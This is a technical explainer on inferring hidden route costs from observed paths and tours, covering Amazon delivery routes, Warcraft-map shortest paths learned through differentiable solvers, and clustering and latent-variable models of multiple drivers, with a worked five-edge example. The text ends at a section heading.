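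The loss is the largest number in the last column, 5. With all-zero costs the loss is 4, because s–b–t costs the same as s–a–t and differs from it in four edges. The loss is zero only if s–a–t costs at least 4 less than s–b–t and at least 3 less than the direct road, which is impossible with all-zero costs. Fixing the length of the cost vector at 1 would also exclude all-zero costs, but it would make the problem non-convex.

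The margin comes from a geometric argument about the cone of consistent costs. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* proposes choosing the incenter, the vector that makes the largest angle with the cone's boundary, because small errors in the observations are least likely to make it inconsistent. With slightly different distances, finding the incenter amounts to finding the shortest cost vector that satisfies a margin. If no costs satisfy all the margins, the loss measures the shortfall.

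If the analyst also penalizes large costs and has no prior costs, the method becomes maximum margin planning, which Ratliff and colleagues used for robots. In the five-edge network, the smallest nonnegative costs that satisfy the margins are 0 for both edges of s–a–t, 2 each for s–b and b–t, and 3 for the direct road. Zero is an implausible estimate for the two roads that the traveller uses. The delivery method instead starts from distances and does not penalize large costs.

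To compute the loss, the algorithm has to find the route with the largest value in the last column. An ordinary solver can find it if the algorithm first adds 1 to the cost of every edge on the observed route and subtracts 1 from the cost of every other edge. In the example, the costs 2, 4, 2, 3, 5 become 3, 5, 1, 2, 4, and the cheapest route is s–b–t, as required. For tours, the changed problem is still a travelling-salesman problem, so the same solver works for both learning and prediction.

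Subtracting 1 can make some costs negative. Dijkstra's algorithm requires nonnegative costs, but negative costs aren't a problem for tours. All tours of the same nodes have the same number of edges, so adding a large enough constant to every edge's cost makes all the costs positive without changing which tour is cheapest.

Each learning step lowers the costs of edges that only the driver used and raises the costs of edges that only the solver used, without letting any cost fall below zero. With a step size of 1, the first step changes the costs in the example to 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, and the loss falls from 5 to 2. The solver then returns the direct road, and the next step changes the costs to 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, which reduces the loss to zero. For the Amazon data, the researchers used much smaller steps and went through the training routes five times, in a new random order each time.

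The learned part of an edge's cost changes only if a driver's tour or a solver's tour uses that edge during training. Every other pair of zones keeps its straight-line distance as its cost, even if that doesn't match drivers' preferences. When the researchers started all the costs at the same value instead, the final score was worse. The prior costs therefore affect the result, as they do in minimal adjustment.

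Like maximum margin planning, the loss can't determine which tour to favour when drivers are evenly split between different tours. The data then provide no basis for changing the starting distances.

### What each modelling step added

The final model scored 0.0302, which would have placed it second among the 48 finalists. But the researchers worked on it after the competition, when they could read the other entries, some of which had already described the zone-ID patterns. The scoring is also lenient, since the model earned this score despite putting about 32% of the zones in the wrong position, though usually not far from the right one.

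Earlier versions of the work show how much the penalties and the margin contributed.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| van Beek's learned costs, no penalties or margin | 0.0429 |
| General-purpose learning algorithm, no penalties | 0.0553 |
| Early version, no penalties | 0.048 |
| Early version, penalties but no margin | 0.033 |
| Early version, penalties and margin | 0.0319 |
| Final version, penalties and margin | 0.0302 |

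In the early version, the penalties improved the score by about 0.016, while the margin improved it by only 0.001. The three models without penalties score between 0.0429 and 0.0553, even though they learn the same kind of costs. They differ in training details such as the step size and the number of passes through the data, so part of the apparent benefit of any new component may come from better training. Even the best model without penalties scores much worse than the final one.

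Each training pass solves one tour of the zones for every training route, so the choice of solver affects training time. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues compared Gurobi, which is exact, with two approximate solvers. The scores below are for the whole test set, and the times are for the largest depot, which has 1,133 training routes.

| Solver | Training data | Score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
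| Gurobi (exact) | 20% | 0.0334 | 15.59 |
| | 100% | 0.0302 | 78.13 |
| LKH-3 (approximate) | 20% | 0.0335 | 17.87 |
| | 100% | 0.0302 | 84.62 |
| OR-Tools (approximate) | 20% | 0.0337 | 12.72 |
| | 100% | 0.0306 | 69.51 |

With so few zones, the exact solver was faster than LKH-3 and only slightly slower than OR-Tools. Using the approximate solvers hardly changed the score, because a nearly optimal tour usually leads to the same corrections. The amount of data mattered more. With OR-Tools and a fifth of the data, a single pass took about two and a half minutes and gave a score of 0.0341, which would also have come second.

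### Rules from similar past routes

In the winning entry, Cook and colleagues used Amazon's travel times instead of learning costs, and added rules for the order of the zones. Their program repeatedly removes three or four edges from a tour and reconnects the pieces. It accepts the new tour if that tour is shorter and breaks the rules no more than the old one did.

Some of the rules come from a past route. For each new delivery list, the program picks the past route from the same depot that shares the most zones with the list, giving extra weight to routes that Amazon rated highly. If the driver on that route visited one zone before another, the new tour should do the same. Combining several past routes gave no improvement.

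Other rules come from the zone IDs. The program groups zones whose IDs share letters or numbers and requires a tour to finish each group before starting the next. Within a group, it visits the zones in ascending or descending ID order. The team tested the rules on the 1,107 selected training routes and never used a route as its own model.

| Rules | Score |
|---|---|
| None (fastest tour) | 0.0703 |
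| Finish each zone before the next | 0.0487 |
| Also finish each group of zones before the next | 0.0382 |
| Also follow the order of the IDs | 0.0278 |
| Also follow the zone order of the most similar past route | 0.0205 |
| Also follow that route's order of groups | 0.0199 |

Adding the delivery windows to the full set of rules made the predictions worse, raising the score to 0.0215. In the competition, an earlier version of the program took 109 seconds to extract its rules from the training data, although the organizers allowed 12 hours.

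Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues point out that the winning program needs the whole collection of past routes for each prediction, while their model needs only the learned costs. Van Beek adds that learned costs don't depend on how a company codes its zones and are easy to update when new tours arrive. The costs in van Beek's own model are independent of the zone coding, but those in the final model are not, because it adds penalties based on the zone IDs.

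The entries that used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) did poorly. One treated a tour as a series of decisions, which requires a separate state for every set of visited stops. With 148 stops, there are more than 10⁴⁴ such sets. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues blame the poor results on how quickly the number of states grows with the number of stops. They note that another IRL entry used a neural network to compute each edge's cost from features of its nodes, without considering the neighbouring edges. Their own method learns all the zone costs together.

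Three members of the neural-network team later worked on a method that leaves the planning to a standard travelling-salesman solver. In *Solving the Traveling Salesman Problem with Unknown Edge Costs via Expert Demonstrations*, Agarwal, Song and colleagues still learn edge costs with a loss inspired by IRL, but their method's complexity doesn't grow with route length. They report better results on the Amazon data than other learning-based methods, so the weak results in the competition are not good evidence against learning rewards from tours.

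### Drivers' preferences or Amazon's planning

Patterns that people found by hand probably account for most of the success. Requiring tours to finish each zone before starting the next gave a score of 0.0487 with ordinary travel times. The models that add learned costs to this rule, but no ID penalties, scored between 0.0429 and 0.0553. Cook and colleagues' rules based on IDs reached 0.0278 without copying the zone order of any past route, slightly better than the final learned model's 0.0302. These comparisons are rough because the rule-based scores come from the selected training routes, while the learned models' scores come from the hidden routes, which may have been harder.

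With the exact solver, using all the training data instead of a fifth of it improved the final model's score from 0.0334 to 0.0302. The ID penalties are the same in both cases, so the improvement must come from the learned costs.

It is less clear whether the patterns reflect what drivers want. On one route that Cook and colleagues examined, the driver visited zones A-2.1D, A-2.2D and A-2.3D, and then A-2.3C, A-2.2C and A-2.1C. This order could be a convenient way to cover a neighbourhood, but it could also come from Amazon's software. The drivers received computed tours and adjusted them along the way, much as Google Maps users start from a suggested route.

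Amazon didn't release the tours its planning software computed, and Cook and colleagues say this makes it hard to tell whether their program recovers the drivers' behaviour or just Amazon's planning. A model could score well by imitating the software while learning nothing about parking or awkward roads. With the computed tours, an analyst could look at where drivers departed from them, since the drivers' own knowledge would be easiest to detect there.

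## Game maps: training a cost model through a shortest-path solver

Nobody knows the true costs behind a real driver's choice of route, so studies of drivers can test inferred costs only by the routes they predict. *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* (Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test with known costs. Its maps are made of square tiles from the strategy game Warcraft II, and each type of terrain has a fixed cost between 0.8 and 9.2. A neural network receives a picture of the map and outputs a cost for every square. Dijkstra's algorithm then finds the lowest-cost path from the top left corner to the bottom right. Assigning each square's cost to every edge that leads into it turns the map into a network like the earlier ones.

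The training data are 10,000 maps, each marked with one lowest-cost path. The network never receives the terrain costs. Unlike the models of Pittsburgh's taxi drivers, it receives no list of features either, so it has to learn from the pixels what distinguishes low-cost squares from high-cost ones.

Many maps have several minimum-cost paths, so a predicted path counts as correct if its true cost equals the minimum, even if it differs from the marked path. For comparison, Vlastelica and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, to output the path directly.

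| Map size | Network with solver, new maps | Network alone, new maps |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 12 | 96.0% | 23.0% |
| 18 × 18 | 94.4% | 0.7% |
| 24 × 24 | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| 30 × 30 | 94.0% | 0.0% |

The network alone got at least 95.6% of the training maps right at every size, so it had memorized them. *Casper* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) did much better without a solver by adding a layer that forces the output to be a valid path. Its network found a cheapest path on 78.7% of the 12 × 12 maps, but on only 12.1% of the 30 × 30 maps. With a solver, accuracy hardly falls as the maps grow, because the network only has to learn the terrain costs and Dijkstra's algorithm finds the path. *AAC* (2026), which also trains a cost model on Warcraft maps, still uses the 96.0% from 2019 as its published reference.

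### Why the gradient is zero

A neural network learns by gradient descent. The training program works out how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. With a solver between the network and the loss, this effect is a product of three factors: how the loss changes with the route, how the route changes with the costs, and how the costs change with the weights. The second factor is almost always zero.

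Suppose the observed route in the five-edge network is again s–a–t, and the neural network currently outputs the costs 2, 4, 2, 3, 6. The three routes then cost 6, 5 and 6, so the solver returns s–b–t. If the loss is the number of edges that are in only one of the two routes, it is 4. Lowering the cost of a–t from 4 to 3.9 doesn't change the solver's route, so the loss doesn't change either. It stays at 4 until the cost of a–t falls to 3, where the loss can drop to zero. The gradient is zero everywhere except at that jump, where it doesn't exist, so it gives the training program no indication that lowering the cost of a–t would reduce the loss.

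Maximum margin planning and the delivery model didn't have this problem, because their losses include the costs of the routes. Those costs change gradually even while the solver's route stays the same.

### Calling the solver twice

Vlastelica and colleagues replace the missing gradient with the difference between two routes:

1. Run the solver with the current costs.
2. Work out how the loss would change if each edge became part of the route. For a loss that counts differing edges, the answer is −1 for edges on the observed route and +1 for all others.
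3. Multiply these numbers by a constant λ, add them to the costs and run the solver again.
4. Subtract the first route vector from the second, divide by λ and use the result as the gradient.

With λ = 1, the costs in the example become 1, 3, 3, 4, 7, and the second call returns s–a–t. The gradient is +1 for s–a and a–t, −1 for s–b and b–t, and 0 for the direct road. Gradient descent therefore lowers the costs of the observed route and raises those of the solver's route. This method changes the costs before the second call to find a better route than the current one. The delivery model changed them in the opposite direction before its solver call, to find the observed route's strongest rival.

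If λ is too small, the second call returns the same route as the first, and the gradient is zero again. With λ = 0.2, for example, s–a–t costs 5.6 and s–b–t costs 5.4, so the solver still returns s–b–t. Vlastelica and colleagues proved that their gradient is the true gradient of a different function, which joins the flat steps of the original loss with slopes. A larger λ widens the slopes, but the function then approximates the original loss less closely. They used λ = 20 on the Warcraft maps and found that the exact value mattered little.

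The method needs no knowledge of how the solver works, so it also applies to tours. But it assumes that the observed routes are optimal, and its loss isn't convex.

### Adding noise to the costs

*Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers* (Berthet, Blondel and colleagues, 2020) adds random noise to the costs before the solver runs. For any single draw of the noise, the solver's route still jumps as the costs change, but the average route vector over all draws changes smoothly, because a small change in costs only slightly alters how often each route is cheapest.

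This average leads to a convenient loss. Let *Z* be a list of random numbers, one for each edge, with an average of zero, and let ε be the strength of the noise. For an observed route *x*, the Fenchel–Young loss is

loss = c·x − E[minimum over *y* in *X* of (c + εZ)·y],

where E means the average over the noise. It is the cost of the observed route minus the expected cost of the best route under noisy costs. Berthet and colleagues write the loss for maximization and include another term, but that term depends only on the observed route and doesn't affect training. The 2025 latent-variable model of ships, taxis and tours uses the same loss.

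The loss can't be negative. In every draw, the best route costs no more than the observed one, so the minimum is at most c·x + εZ·x. Since the noise term averages to zero, the expected minimum is at most c·x.

The gradient comes from the same fact that caused the original problem. In almost every draw, a small change in costs leaves the best route *y\** unchanged. The minimum then changes by exactly as much as the cost of *y\**, so its gradient is the route vector *y\** itself. Averaging over the draws gives

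gradient of the loss = x − E[y\*],

the observed route vector minus the expected route vector under noise. The gradient in the Pittsburgh model had the same form, as a difference between observed and expected feature counts. The loss is also convex in the costs, although it is generally not convex in the weights of a neural network that produces them.

Without noise, the formula reduces to the ordinary suboptimality loss, and each step is simple enough to do by hand. The table starts from the prior costs. With a step size of 0.1, each step lowers the costs on the observed route, s–a–t, by 0.1 and raises those on the solver's route by the same amount. If the routes tie, the solver returns s–b–t.

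| Step | Solver's route | s–a | a–t | s–b | b–t | s–t | Route costs after the step | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 6.0, 5.0, 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | s–b–t | 1.9 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 5.8, 5.2, 5.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | s–t | 1.8 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 5.6, 5.2, 5.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | s–t | 1.7 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 5.4, 5.2, 5.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | s–b–t | 1.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 5.2, 5.4, 5.2 | 0.0 |

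After four steps, the observed route ties for cheapest and the loss is zero. Every cost is within 0.08 of the value given by the smallest squared adjustment to the prior costs. That adjustment also left the observed route tied with its rivals.

### How the noise sets a scale

Noise removes the tie and makes all-zero costs a poor solution. The next table compares the loss with and without independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 on every edge.

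| Costs | Loss without noise | Loss with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.09 |
| 2, 4, 2, 3, 5 (prior costs) | 1 | 1.84 |
| 1, 3, 2, 3, 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 10, 30, 20, 30, 50 | 0 | less than 0.001 |

With all-zero costs, the noise alone determines which route is cheapest. The cheapest of three noisy routes costs −1.09 on average and the observed route costs zero, so the loss is 1.09. The gradient is also nonzero, because the traveller always takes s–a–t but the solver returns it in only about 35% of draws. Training therefore moves away from all-zero costs without a separate rule to exclude them.

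At the prior costs, the solver returns s–a–t in about 16% of draws, s–b–t in 43% and the direct road in 40%. A step of size 0.1 then raises the costs of both rival routes by about 0.04 per edge, instead of alternating between them.

Berthet and colleagues show that the average route depends only on the ratio of the costs to ε. Doubling both leaves it unchanged, so the model measures costs in units of ε. If a traveller varies between routes, how often they take each one determines how large the costs should be in those units. The last two rows show that larger costs keep reducing the loss when the traveller always takes the same route. The Warcraft paths are all optimal, so once the learned costs explain every training path, scaling them up only improves the fit.

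Where the noise is added also matters. Adding independent Gumbel noise (the extreme value noise of the transport models) to each complete route would reproduce the maximum entropy probabilities. If the noise is added to edges instead, routes that share edges also share some of their noise, which partly corrects the maximum entropy model's treatment of overlapping routes. But the predictions then depend on how the mapmaker divided the roads. When all costs are zero, the direct road is the shortest route in only 30% of draws, because it has one noisy edge and the other routes have two. Splitting it into two edges would raise its share to a third.

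The training program can estimate the average route by running the solver on several draws and averaging the results, or by using a single draw. Berthet and colleagues used one draw with ε = 1 for the 12 × 12 Warcraft maps. The network predicted paths on new maps accurately after only a few passes through the training data.

### Smoothing the shortest-path calculation

A third approach changes the solver itself. Lahoud, Schaffernicht and Stork (2024), in *DataSP*, start from the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the lowest cost between every pair of nodes in one run. It goes through the nodes in order. For each node *k*, it checks whether any pair *i* and *j* can be connected more cheaply through *k*:

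M(i, j) = minimum of M(i, j) and M(i, k) + M(k, j).

DataSP replaces the minimum with the soft minimum from the maximum entropy model. The soft minimum changes smoothly with the costs, and a parameter β controls how closely it approximates the true minimum.

The algorithm also calculates the probability that each node *k* is the highest-numbered intermediate node on a path from *i* to *j*. Suppose the nodes in the five-edge network are numbered in the order *s*, *a*, *b*, *t*. With the prior costs and β = 1, the highest-numbered intermediate node between *s* and *t* is *a* with probability 0.155 and *b* with probability 0.422. The probability that there is no intermediate node is 0.422. These are the maximum entropy probabilities of the three routes. Training compares them with how often each node was the highest-numbered intermediate node in the observed paths. If every traveller took s–a–t,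 the loss would be −log 0.155, or about 1.86.

Because the run covers all pairs of nodes, a training step takes as long for one observed path on a map as for thirty. But the work grows with the cube of the number of nodes. For 18 × 18 maps, which have 324 squares, the researchers therefore drew a new random sample of squares at each step, usually 100, and condensed the rest of the map into connections between the sampled squares.

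The researchers compared DataSP with the two-call method of Vlastelica and colleagues in three tests. The first repeated the original experiment. The second used only 350 maps, each with 30 optimal paths between random points on opposite sides. In the third, they multiplied the terrain costs by random factors before computing the training paths, so these paths were usually not optimal. In all three, the trained network had to find a cheapest path from corner to corner on new maps.

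| Training data | Two solver calls | DataSP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 maps, one optimal path each | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| 350 maps, 30 optimal paths each | 82.4% | 92.2% |
| 350 maps, 30 noisy paths each | 24.1% | 51.0% |

With plenty of maps and perfect paths, the two methods are equally good. DataSP allows for imperfect paths and its rival doesn't, which helps explain the large difference in the last row. The obvious competitor is the perturbed loss of Berthet and colleagues, which adds noise to the costs, much as Lahoud and colleagues did to produce these paths. Lahoud and colleagues left it out because the software they tried was already slow on 12 × 12 maps with one path each. They suspected that drawing many noise samples was the cause, but Berthet and colleagues had needed only one sample per step. The table shows that it helps to allow for imperfect paths, but not that a soft minimum does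 this better than noise.

### Costs that are both consistent and learnable

None of these methods guarantees that training will find the best possible network. Mishra, Raj and Vaswani (2024), in *From Inverse Optimization to Feasibility to ERM*, obtain a guarantee for simpler models by returning to the cone of consistent costs. Each training map has its own cone, and a second set contains all the costs that the model could output for some choice of its weights. The aim is to find a point in both sets, and the algorithm alternates between them:

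1. For each map, move the model's current costs to the nearest consistent costs.
2. Refit the model so that its outputs are as close as possible to these adjusted costs.
3. Repeat.

The first step computes the smallest squared adjustment, as Burton and Toint did in 1992, but starts from the model's output rather than prior costs. If the model's costs are a weighted sum of features, both sets are convex. The procedure then converges to a solution, and the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor in each round. If no model fits all the observed paths, it converges to the costs that come closest to fitting them. The guarantee doesn't cover neural networks, for which the researchers use gradient descent on the squared distance to the cones.

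They also require a margin, which rules out all-zero costs. Each edge off the observed route must add at least 1 to the cost of the trip, so in the five-edge network s–b–t must cost at least 2 more than s–a–t, and the direct road at least 1 more. Starting from the prior costs, the first step gives edge costs of 1.125, 3.125, 2.625, 3.625 and 5.25. The routes then cost 4.25, 6.25 and 5.25, so the observed one is the cheapest by the required margins. This works for paths because a short list of linear conditions describes when a path is optimal. Tours have no such list, so the method is less flexible than methods that accept any solver.

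On 12 × 12 and 18 × 18 Warcraft maps, the method matched the marked paths better than every alternative Mishra and colleagues tested, including the two-call method. Measured by the extra true cost of the predicted path, it came second to SPO+, which has the important advantage of learning from the true terrain costs. The researchers didn't test the perturbed loss, which they considered impractical because it may need several solver calls for each update.

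More recent work has tried to reduce these solver calls or cope with changing conditions. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) reports training 4 to 100 times faster than solver-based methods on a 5 × 5 grid, with solutions of similar quality. *IGT-OMD* (2026) uses 12 × 12 Warcraft maps where costs drift and feedback arrives late. It improves on other methods designed for delays by 12% to 21%.

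### Do the learned costs match the terrain?

The accuracy on new maps is evidence that they do, at least in relative terms. The solver receives only the network's costs, so finding a cheapest path on 94% of new 30 × 30 maps requires roughly the right cost ratios wherever they affect the choice of path. DataSP's second test is stronger evidence, because the training paths ran between random points on the edges and the test paths ran from corner to corner. Costs that only reproduced the training routes would probably fail on new trips, like the one from *a* to *b* in the five-edge network.

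Lahoud and colleagues also show pictures of learned costs that closely resemble the true ones, though they give no numerical comparison. Recovery is plausible because the same terrain appears on thousands of maps, and a network tends to assign similar costs to squares that look alike. *IGT-OMD* describes its maps as having four terrain types (grass, forest, water and mountain). If only the terrain matters, the paths have to determine only three cost ratios. A road map where every edge has its own unknown cost would have far more unknowns.

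Some errors would still go unnoticed. The paths don't determine the scale of the costs, and they give little information about terrain that travellers always avoid. For example, if no cheapest path crosses a mountain, doubling the cost of mountains would fit the data equally well.

Vlastelica and colleagues measured recovery directly in an experiment with tours. Their network received pictures of national flags and placed each one at a point on a globe. A travelling-salesman solver then computed the shortest tour, and training compared it with the shortest tour through the countries' capitals. The network never received the capitals' locations. On new sets of 40 flags, the network and solver together found the correct tour 96.7% of the time. After the researchers rotated and, if necessary, mirrored the learned globe to fit the real one best, the learned locations were on average 11 to 69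 km from the real capitals, depending on the number of flags per tour.

The globe made this possible by fixing the scale. A small patch of a sphere is nearly flat, and shrinking a flat map doesn't change which tour is shortest. The network could therefore get stuck with all the capitals much too close together. To prevent this, the researchers added a force that pushed the points apart during part of the training. Once the points were spread over the whole globe, its curvature limited which sets of distances were possible.

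Real trips lack two advantages of the Warcraft maps, where the picture contains everything that determines the costs and all the paths on a map come from the same costs. Lahoud and colleagues also tested DataSP on taxi trips in central San Francisco, using a network of 355 nodes. It matched the driver's exact route on 21.5% of trips, compared with 15.9% for the two-call method and 13.5% for the shortest route by straight-line distances between nodes.

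## Ships, taxis and tours: a latent-variable model of many hidden cost functions

All the paths on a Warcraft map are optimal under the same terrain costs, while a city's taxi trips come from many drivers, who may each have their own costs. An analyst could fit separate costs for each driver if the records showed who drove each trip and every driver had made enough trips, but often the records contain only the routes.

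The difficulty appears with just two drivers on the five-edge network with two-way roads. Driver 1 dislikes the direct road, which may be a motorway. Driver 2 likes it and dislikes the roads through *a*.

| | s–a | a–t | s–b | b–t | s–t | Cost of s–a–t | Cost of s–b–t | Cost of s–t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Driver 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
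| Average | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Driver 1 takes s–a–t and driver 2 takes the direct road. Averaging their costs makes s–b–t the cheapest route, though neither driver would choose it. A single cost vector can make both observed routes optimal, but only if the routes tie, so it can't predict which driver will take which route.

A single cost vector also wastes information. From *b* to *t*, driver 1 goes direct at a cost of 4, while driver 2 goes through *s* at a cost of 3. Someone who has watched a driver travel from *s* to *t* can therefore predict that driver's trip from *b* to *t*, but only with a model that has separate costs for the two kinds of driver.

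### Sorting routes into clusters

One solution is to assume that the routes come from a fixed number of groups, each with its own costs. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, find the groups by expectation–maximization (EM), a standard method for data with missing labels:

1. Choose the number of clusters. Give each one random feature weights and a share of the routes.
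2. For each route, compute the probability that it belongs to each cluster. This is proportional to the cluster's share times the probability of the route under the cluster's costs.
3. Set each cluster's share to its average membership probability. Refit its weights by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), counting each route in proportion to its probability of membership.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

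Suppose the costs learned for two equally large clusters match those of drivers 1 and 2, and route probabilities follow the maximum entropy model. The route s–a–t then belongs to cluster 1 with probability 0.997, and the direct road with probability 0.002. The route s–b–t belongs to cluster 1 with probability 0.85, because its cost is one unit above the minimum for driver 1 but three units above the minimum for driver 2.

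Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the method on a five-by-five grid with puddles, which one expert walked around and another ignored. The algorithm recovered both behaviours from 12 unlabelled paths. It used five clusters, three of which were copies. It split its estimate between the two experts for paths that either could have taken.

In a second test, a person drove a simulated car in four styles, such as avoiding collisions but being willing to leave the road. The learner then had to continue a new drive in one of these styles. It did better when it clustered the earlier drives than when it pooled them all or ignored them.

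Later work dealt with some of the method's weaknesses. EM can settle on a poor solution if it starts badly, so *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) first groups the demonstrations by their features. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) infers the number of clusters from the data by letting each demonstration join an existing cluster or start a new one. *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations* (Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman, 2022) argues that existing methods fail to learn the right rewards from demonstrations that fit several intentions, and proposes a new form of clustering. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that most multi-intention methods can handle only discrete states, though this matters less on a road network, where the states are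 discrete.

Clustering also works without IRL. *Jointly Recovering Destination Attractiveness and Spatial Preference Segments from Observed Tours* (Hasada and Honma, 2026) studies 2,931 holiday car tours among 51 municipalities in Hokkaido, Japan. It takes travel costs as known and infers how much each destination is worth to visitors. In its network, visiting a destination means crossing an extra edge whose cost is the negative of the destination's value, so a worthwhile tour becomes a shortest path.

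No single set of values can make every tour optimal, so Hasada and Honma let each tour fall short of optimal, and they minimize the total shortfall. Their algorithm alternates between assigning tours to segments and refitting the values for each segment. Travel costs are in money, so the values are too, which removes the usual ambiguity of scale.

With three segments, tastes differed for the coastal centres, the area around Sapporo and the inland lakes. The inferred values were uncorrelated with visit counts in the same data (r = −0.01) but moderately correlated with tourist arrivals in a separate survey (r = 0.40). This is some evidence that they reflect more than the tours they were inferred from. Their correlation of 0.60 with the cost of reaching a destination is weaker evidence, since a long detour is optimal only if the destination is worth it.

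The analysts had to choose the number of segments, and the model assigns the same values to everyone in a segment. This suits travellers who fall into a few types. If dislike of motorways varies gradually from person to person, any boundary between segments is arbitrary.

### Variational autoencoders

A latent variable can describe gradual differences in costs. Each route gets a code, which is a short list of numbers, instead of a cluster label, and nearby codes stand for similar costs. Lahoud and colleagues presented such a model, the inverse optimization latent variable model (IO-LVM), at NeurIPS 2025. It is based on the variational autoencoder.

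An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses an input, here a route vector, into a code, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the input from the code. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, usually a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code, and the decoder receives a code drawn at random from this distribution. Training also keeps these distributions close to a fixed prior distribution, so that decoding codes drawn from the prior produces new examples.

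The aim is to make the observed data probable. If *z* is the code, the probability of a route *x* is an average of p(x | z) over all codes, which is too hard to compute for a neural network. For any encoder distribution q(z | x), however, the following identity holds:

log p(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x))

Here E is an average over codes from the encoder, and p(z) is the prior. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. The last term involves p(z | x), the unknown true distribution of codes given the route. Dropping this term can only lower the right-hand side, so the other two terms form a lower bound on log p(x). Training maximizes this bound, called the evidence lower bound.

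The first term of the bound rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes codes that stray from the prior. If the prior is a standard normal distribution, each number in the code adds a penalty of

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²).

A number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has no penalty but contains no information about the route. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, it gives the decoder much more information, and the penalty is about 2.3.

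An ordinary variational autoencoder is poorly suited to routes because its decoder gives each edge a probability of being used, and rounding these probabilities may not produce a route. In the five-edge network, for example, s–a and b–t might have probabilities above one half and the other edges below it, which leaves two edges that don't meet.

### Putting a solver after the decoder

IO-LVM's decoder outputs edge costs instead of edge probabilities, and a solver turns the costs into a route. For each training route, the algorithm works as follows:

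1. The encoder receives the route vector, and optionally the start and target, and outputs μ and σ for each number in the code.
2. The program draws a code *z* = μ + σ × (random normal noise). Writing the draw this way lets gradients pass back to μ and σ.
3. The decoder turns *z* into one cost per edge. A final function makes all the costs positive.
4. The program adds random noise to the costs, and the solver finds the cheapest route. For paths, the solver is Dijkstra's algorithm and also receives the start and target. For tours, it is a travelling-salesman solver.
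5. The program computes the loss and updates both networks.

The loss copies the form of the evidence lower bound, with the sign reversed:

loss = E[Fenchel–Young loss] + β × KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The Fenchel–Young loss, from the work on Warcraft maps, is the cost of the observed route minus the expected cost of the best route under noisy costs. It replaces the log-probability of the route, so the total is no longer strictly a bound on the probability of the data. The analyst chooses the weight β.

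Suppose each of the two drivers is described by a one-number code z, from which the decoder outputs the costs 2 + z, 4 + z, 1, 4 and 6 − 4z, in the order of the earlier table. Driver 1 then has the code −1 and driver 2 has the code 1.

| Code z | Cost of s–a–t | Cost of s–b–t | Cost of s–t | Best route from s to t | Best route from b to t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 5 | 10 | s–a–t | b–t |
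| 0 | 6 | 5 | 6 | s–b–t | b–t |
| 0.5 | 7 | 5 | 4 | s–t | b–t |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 2 | s–t | b–s–t |

Training has to find such codes from the routes alone. Suppose the encoder first gives both observed routes a code of 0, and there is no noise. For the direct road, the solver returns s–b–t, and the loss is 6 − 5 = 1. The gradient with respect to the costs is the observed route vector minus the solver's, which is +1 for s–t and −1 for s–b and b–t. Of these three edges, only s–t has a cost that depends on *z*. That cost falls by 4 for each unit of *z*, so the gradient with respect to *z* is −4. A step of size 0.1 moves the code to 0.4, where the direct road is cheapest. For s–a–t, the gradient is +2, and the same step size moves the code to −0.2. The codes of the two routes move apart, although the program was not given the number of drivers.

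The table also shows why the encoder should output a distribution, since one observed route only narrows the code to a range. Every code above 0.25 makes the direct road the cheapest route from *s* to *t*, but only codes above 0.75 make the cheapest route from *b* to *t* pass through *s*.

### One solver call, and noise that favours no route

The solver is the slowest part of training, and estimating the average over the noise accurately would take many solver calls for each route. Lahoud and colleagues use only one, as Berthet and colleagues did on the small Warcraft maps. The gradient from one random draw of the code and the noise equals, in expectation, the gradient of the full average. The errors of single draws largely cancel over many batches of 200 or 250 routes.

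Even so, the taxi experiment took about two days on a 24-core processor, while the others took at most a few hours. Lahoud and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited to problems with fast solvers.

The noise requires an assumption about the number of edges in each route. As with the direct road in the five-edge network, independent noise on every edge affects how often the solver returns routes with different numbers of edges. If the noise on each edge has variance σ², a route with *n* edges has total noise variance nσ². Lahoud and colleagues prove that if all routes have the same number of edges, the noise leaves every route's expected cost unchanged and gives every route the same variance.

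Tours of the same nodes always meet this condition. Paths meet it only roughly, but the researchers argue that the approximation is reasonable for their ship and taxi networks, which have evenly spaced nodes and no long shortcuts.

They also conclude that routes with equal costs are equally likely to affect the gradient, which doesn't follow when routes overlap. For example, if three routes have equal costs and the same number of edges, and two of them share half their edges while the third shares none, then with normal noise the third is cheapest in about 38% of draws and each of the others in about 31%.

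### Do codes represent costs?

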